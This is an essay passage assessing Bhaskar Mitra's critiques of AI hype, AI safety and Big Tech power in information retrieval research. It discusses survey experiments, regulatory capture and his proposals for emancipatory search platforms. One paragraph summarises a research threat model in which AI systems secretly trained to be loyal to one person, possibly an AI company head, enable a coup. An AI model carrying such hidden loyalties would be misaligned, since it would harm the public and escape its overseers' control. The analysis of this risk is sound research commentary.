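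In July 2025 Mitra called the promises of AI utopia "evidence-free". He compared generative AI to inventors who, instead of a car, build a rough imitation of the carriage driver, which the real driver then has to sit beside and correct. This was a fair picture of many office tools at the time, but it doesn't fit a system that solves a problem no human had solved, because there is no human solution to imitate. He never said that LLMs were useless, and in the same month he wrote of "incredible progress" in language modelling. His doubt that AI will magically end war or climate change still holds. But readers who concluded from his posts that the claims about capability were mostly marketing would have been badly wrong about the following year.

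The results also make one of Mitra's distinctions harder to maintain. He exempts AI for science from his criticism because, he says, such models need far less computing power to train and have a clearer path to benefiting society. Many specialised models do still take less computing power to train, but general-purpose LLMs now do scientific work too. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

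These results weaken Mitra's argument about hype but strengthen his argument about industry capture. They don't settle who benefits, as the enzyme case shows. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, considered the enzyme result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts. Still, a company that owns both the model and the platform on which scientists discuss their ideas has an unusually strong position in disputes over credit. If the most productive scientific tools are also the most expensive models, universities will depend on the models' owners more than they did in 2025.

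### AI safety and existential risk

Mitra is also suspicious of people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. His slides describe AI safety as a community with "backing from powerful elites and huge capital", rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. He contrasts this community with corporate Responsible AI, which he thinks may criticise only what doesn't threaten profit. In the chapter, Mitra and colleagues argue that talk of "unsubstantiated imagined future concerns" shifts attention from the people AI harms today, and that regulation aimed at those concerns strengthens the companies that already have the technology. They add that frightening stories make AI look important and attract investment, and that the same people often spread both the hype and the fear.

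Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi directly tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They showed participants different headlines about AI and then asked how much various risks worried them. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. The total amount of public concern is apparently not fixed, so worrying more about one danger doesn't have to mean worrying less about another. Research grants and legislators' time are closer to fixed, but the experiments didn't measure them.

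*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper Mitra co-wrote, provides evidence against the claim about regulation. Birhane and colleagues read 100 news articles and recorded the arguments used to justify industry influence over AI rules. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. None of the 11 recurring arguments they found was about existential risk, although part of the sample came from the months around the UK's AI safety summit in 2023. The sample is small and most of it comes from Reuters, but it suggests that companies mostly try to avoid regulation and seldom use fear of extinction to obtain rules that suit them.

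Some safety researchers also study the danger that worries Mitra most. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check, especially if someone had secretly trained the systems to be loyal to one person. They include the heads of AI companies among the people who might attempt a coup, which suggests that safety research does not always look for threats outside the industry.

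The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, has given Mitra evidence both for and against his view. In 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, which supported the suspicion that the same people were promoting both the technology and the fear. In November 2026 the center organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, when a reputation for safety was worth a lot of money. The statement criticises Anthropic for recklessness, and Mitra would want it to address ownership as well, but it is plainly an attack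 on a powerful company by people he describes as having powerful backers.

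## What he asks of researchers, inside and outside companies

Mitra wants researchers to change what they work on and, in some cases, whom they work for. His proposals begin with the question of whose needs should come first when a search engine can't meet everyone's.

### Society first, the owner last

In *Search and Society*, Mitra draws a pyramid of needs, inspired by the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy and by the way of life of the Siksika, a Blackfoot people. At the base are the needs he considers most fundamental, those of society, which include public health education, informed citizens and social movements. The needs of users and content producers come next, and those of the system's owner come last. He thinks this reverses commercial practice, where the owner's revenue, market share and brand drive the important design decisions.

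Suppose a local newspaper spends weeks investigating a polluted river, and a search engine summarises the story above its results. The reader gets a quick answer, and the search company keeps the reader on a page with its own adverts, but the newspaper loses a visit that would have helped pay for its next investigation. Mitra would have engineers first ask how the summary affects local reporting. They might then shorten it, or the company might share its revenue with the newspaper, which Mitra suggests in *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*.

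The pyramid puts users and producers on the same level, so it doesn't settle conflicts between them, such as when a reader wants a full summary and a newspaper wants the reader to visit its site. It also doesn't specify what society needs, or how much individual users should lose for a small public benefit. A majority could call almost anything a social need, including access to a minority's search records. To rule that out, Mitra needs a standard for a good society.

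### From a good system to a good society

In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, Mitra proposes nondomination as that standard. He takes it from critical theory, particularly from Christian Fuchs, whose goal is a "classless, nondominative, co-operative, participatory democracy". The table summarizes his contrast between this critical frame and the liberal frame of most earlier work on fairness.

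| | Liberal frame | Critical frame |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fair, confidential, transparent and sustainable system | Social justice, emancipation and democracy |
| Methods | Fair ranking, fact-checking, privacy tools, explanations | Repair, refusal, rival technologies, political organising |
| Politics | Individual rights, equality, free speech, market economies | Anti-racist, feminist, pro-labour and anti-capitalist, among others |

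A recruitment site that wants equally qualified men and women to get equal exposure has to record or guess everyone's gender to check whether they do. Equal exposure would satisfy a researcher who cares only about fair ranking, but Mitra would also ask who controls the new database. A government could use such records to target the people the project was supposed to help, so he might conclude that nobody should build the database.

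A careful researcher in the liberal frame would also worry about the database, since privacy is one of that frame's goals. The two frames differ more clearly if the site solves both problems but becomes the only place where most people can find work. The system is then fair and private, but by Mitra's standard the work is unfinished because one company has enormous power over job seekers.

Nondomination doesn't obviously require anti-capitalism, though. A supporter of markets could argue that strong competition law prevents domination better than public ownership does. Mitra makes anti-capitalism part of the critical frame without answering that argument.

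### Research to refuse and institutions to build

Mitra uses the term "emancipatory IR" for research guided by this standard. By his definition, it covers both studying and building ways of finding information that work against oppression of every kind, as part of a wider political movement. His method, adapted from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, is to diagnose the harm, imagine a workable alternative, and explain how to get there.

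Some of Mitra's proposals ask researchers to refuse certain work or funding. He wants the field to agree on red lines, such as a ban on information retrieval research into generative advertising and other technologies whose main purpose is to manipulate public opinion at scale. He also wants researchers to turn down money from governments and security agencies for work that could help them spy on people. His example is better search across languages, which also helps an agency read foreigners' messages.

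A ban on generative advertising would need careful wording. The experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which chatbots steered readers towards sponsored books, is some of the best evidence that such advertising works, and a ban on the whole topic would have stopped it. Mitra asks for evidence-based criticism of persuasive AI, so he presumably wants an exception for people who test these systems, but their methods can also help people build them. The field also could not enforce the ban inside companies, which could carry on without publishing if conferences rejected their papers.

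He also wants researchers to build public-service search platforms and to explore worker-owned cooperatives as alternatives to ordinary companies. He asks them to support unions in universities and industry, join protests and look after colleagues who face reprisals. The Information Retrieval Research Journal, which published two of his papers, is already a small example of one of these alternatives, since it charges neither authors nor readers.

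### Platforms that communities can change

Mitra's most detailed proposal for a platform is in his paper with Nicola Neophytou and Sireesh Gururaja. They draw on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who wrote *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*. Freire criticised teaching in which the teacher deposits knowledge in passive students, and wanted teachers and students to learn together by examining the students' own situation. Mitra and his colleagues compare technologists to teachers and users to students. They define technologists as people who have the power to change the system, and users as people who have to ask for changes.

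Participatory design, in which designers consult users or work alongside them, leaves this division in place because the designers can still say no. Under an approach called Freirean design, technologists would deliberately leave the platform unfinished so that communities could build parts of it themselves. A group of Dalit historians, for example, might make a results page about caste. A library could combine that page with its own material without asking the historians, who could withdraw the page if they disliked the result.

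The paper lists eight design problems without claiming to solve them. Oppressors could also use the platform's openness. The platform must remove child sexual abuse material quickly, but the same tools could be used for censorship. The project needs to pay communities for their work so that it doesn't depend on their free labour. When many people left Twitter for the decentralised network Mastodon in 2022, they struggled with choices such as which server to join, and a search platform that requires more effort from its users could lose them too.

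Mitra and colleagues speculate that the design could grow because communities would work independently, without a central team. They acknowledge that this is hard to predict before trying it. Independent groups could probably make results pages, but a web search engine also needs a huge, constantly updated index, which is harder to divide among volunteers. Mitra and colleagues expect OpenWebSearch.EU, a European project to build open search infrastructure, to attract more money than their own project and perhaps to develop technology they need. But they object that it is built around European interests and leaves out the global south.

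### Three questions about a cheaper model

Mitra also wants authors to explain how their work will benefit anyone. He and Maria Heuss chaired the IR-for-Good track at the 2026 European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR), and used it to try out a new section in papers on their theory of change. This is an account of how a piece of work should lead to a social result, and what must hold for it to do so. In the call they published on his blog, Mitra and Heuss ask, in substance:

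1. What social need does the work address, and how?
2. What must be true for it to have this effect, and how likely is that?
3. What new harms could it cause?

One of their examples is a paper claiming that a more efficient model helps the environment. Suppose a company answers a million queries a day and uses 10 units of energy per thousand, or 10,000 units a day. The new model halves the energy per query. The first question is easy to answer. The need is to reduce the environmental damage from computing, and the model contributes by using less energy for each query.

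The second is harder, because the saving depends on the number of queries. At a million a day, the total falls to 5,000 units, but at two million it is back to 10,000, and at three million it reaches 15,000. If a model cuts energy per query by a share *s*, the total falls only if use grows by a factor of less than 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). A 90% cut would therefore save energy until use had grown tenfold. When greater efficiency makes a resource so much cheaper to use that total consumption rises, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

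But a rising total isn't enough to show that the new model did harm. If use would have reached 2.5 million queries anyway, the old model would have consumed 25,000 units. The new model consumes 15,000 even if its low cost attracts another half a million queries, so it saves 10,000 units even though the total has gone up. The paper therefore needs an estimate of how many queries exist only because the model is cheap.

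For the third question, university researchers might consider whether the company will put the model into products that previously used only simple word matching, or use the paper to make its growth look green. They can't control either decision, but they could still honestly say that they have made search cheaper to run and that the environmental benefit depends on the company.

Mitra and Heuss only ask whether greater use will cancel the saving. By June 2026, Mitra writes that this paradox, together with companies' power and incentives, is likely to make work on such savings ineffective. He gives no usage figures to support this.

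The call required the section in papers proposing new tools, methods, resources or interventions. Anand, Urbano and colleagues (2026), including Mitra and Heuss, say in *Report on the 48th European Conference on Information Retrieval (ECIR 2026)* that the track "encouraged" the section, but they also list it among the year's new requirements. Position papers, which make up most of Mitra's recent work, were exempt because they should make such an argument anyway.

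### Staying in a company or leaving it

Mitra wrote *Search and Society* while he was still at Microsoft Research. In it, he advised industry researchers to use their closeness to large systems to find problems, publicise them and work on them with universities. He called their workplaces "sites for resistance". The paper even mentions organising to abolish Big Tech as something the field might consider. Microsoft's name is on the first page, so at least one large company employed someone who published strong criticism of the industry. But Mitra did not reveal anything damaging about Microsoft's own conduct, which would have been a harder test of the company's tolerance for criticism.

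In June 2025 Microsoft told Mitra it was laying him off. The next month he announced in "Why I am leaving big tech…" that he would not look for another job at a large technology company or a typical Silicon Valley start-up. In his 2026 paper he says only that he decided to leave because of the industry's harmful impact. He had thought about leaving for years, so this may be a fair account of his motives, but it leaves out that Microsoft laid him off first.

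Mitra gives three main reasons in the post. The first is the war in Gaza, which he calls a genocide, citing Amnesty International and a UN committee among others; Israel rejects the charge. He accuses large technology companies of supporting and profiting from the war and of silencing employees who object. The second is the hype around AI. The third is what has happened to Responsible AI, the work on fairness and other harms that companies do partly in-house. Mitra says employees may talk about fairness as long as the company looks responsible, but they must look for the "bad actors" elsewhere and never criticise the company's wealth, power or military work. His insider testimony is useful, but he doesn't describe particular papers that managers blocked.

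His departure doesn't refute his earlier advice. Someone inside a company can still see search logs that outsiders can't, and Mitra's warning that fairness audits may miss dissatisfied users came from that kind of experience. But he has changed his estimate of how much such a person can say. In January 2026 he and his co-authors wrote that technologists, many of whom depend on industry jobs or military-linked funding, are unlikely to take the risks that revolutionary change requires. He hasn't given up on everyone in industry, where he still wants unions.

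Leaving is also easier for some people than others. Mitra acknowledges that he had permanent residence in Canada and enough money for the short term. An engineer whose visa depends on her job risks much more by speaking out. Mitra asks the field to support whistleblowers and protect people from reprisals, but doesn't say who would pay such an engineer's rent or legal fees.

A dispute at Google shows what can happen when company researchers criticise a technology their employer relies on. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after managers objected to a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Gebru said managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, and that the company then fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said the paper ignored too much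 relevant work. Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published it in 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

Google's objections didn't keep the criticism out of print, but other employees could see what might happen to them if they pressed such a point. Companies have also invited outsiders to look for faults. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had more than 50 outside experts test the model, and it published some of the problems they found. A company can use that sort of criticism to improve its product. Mitra is more concerned with criticism that questions whether the company should have so much power, and neither episode directly tests how companies respond to that.

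### Universal aims and local choices

Mitra distrusts alignment work that assumes universal values, yet he calls for universal emancipation. He reconciles the two by arguing that people can share this aim while pursuing it by different methods. Oppression takes different forms in a US city, a Rio favela and a poor neighbourhood of Kolkata, so the people affected should decide what to build. The distinction is reasonable, but the equal humanity of all people is itself a universal value. His objection to companies choosing a model's values is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether universal values exist.

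Local control creates a further problem when a community wants to exclude or humiliate others. Mitra and colleagues would limit what communities can choose by giving the platform's governing body a mandate for emancipatory outcomes, but someone has to interpret that mandate. They faced this problem on a small scale when they planned their workshop on justice, emancipation, democracy and information access (JEDI), and said they would ask anyone to leave who tried to debate whether a group of people deserves justice. That rule is sensible for a one-day meeting, but on a platform with millions of users, the people who apply such a rule would hold some of the power that Mitra wants to take from today's owners.

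Mitra can partly answer the complaint that he first welcomed many visions of the future and now wants one critical approach. He never meant that every vision was acceptable, and the critical approach draws on traditions as different as feminism, anarchism and decolonial thought. He also says that nobody can impose this approach from above.

Trippas, Culpepper and colleagues, including Mitra, warn in *Report from the 4th Strategic Workshop on Information Retrieval in Lorne* (2025) that explicit values could divide the field, exclude some research topics and make it harder to get datasets and internships from industry. Researchers who rule out certain methods may also build less effective systems and have trouble publishing in the best venues.

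Public platforms are open to capture too. Mitra and colleagues would spread the platform's machines, management and funding across many places, so that a government could not control it by putting pressure on just one. They would also give people ways around government blocks, as the messaging app Signal does. They say the platform should respect the law "where possible" but put human rights and social justice first. This may be the right principle under a dictatorship, but few governments will fund a service whose operators reserve the right to disobey them.

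### Who has taken up the ideas

Trippas and colleagues describe SWIRL 2025, a workshop whose participants came from a list of 60 invited researchers. Mitra was a member of one of its seven focus groups, which worked on societal, democratic and emancipatory values. When the organisers asked participants beforehand which topics mattered, generative IR came up 19 times, evaluation and efficiency 16 times, and ethics, fairness and social responsibility 9 times. Mitra's ideas were on the agenda, but most participants came to discuss other topics.

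At ECIR 2026 the organisers moved the IR-for-Good track into the main conference from the final day, when it had run alongside the workshops. The track accepted 19 of 56 submissions (34%). Those 19 were about one in seven of the papers accepted across the full, findings, short, resource, reproducibility and IR-for-Good categories. This is a respectable share, though Anand and colleagues give no earlier figures to show whether it has grown. The track's best paper measured the political stance of large language models, and the runner-up examined bias in book recommendations at Danish public libraries. Judging by their titles, both are closer to the fairness work that Mitra finds too narrow than to building rival institutions.

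The JEDI workshop, planned for the SIGIR conference in Melbourne in July 2026, was supposed to end with an hour of work on a shared manifesto. Mitra and colleagues scheduled a second workshop, also aimed at producing a manifesto, for 6 November at the annual meeting of the Association for Information Science and Technology. They announced it before the Melbourne meeting, so it doesn't suggest that the first attempt failed. A finished manifesto would be better evidence than these plans of what participants could agree on.

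Mitra's clearest success so far is a smaller change, to the rules against harassment and discrimination at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional body to which SIGIR belongs. He noticed that the rules did not mention caste and wrote to Vanessa Murdock, then chair of SIGIR, who raised it with the ACM. By April 2026, a little over a year after he noticed the gap, the ACM had added caste to its anti-harassment policy and its diversity statement.
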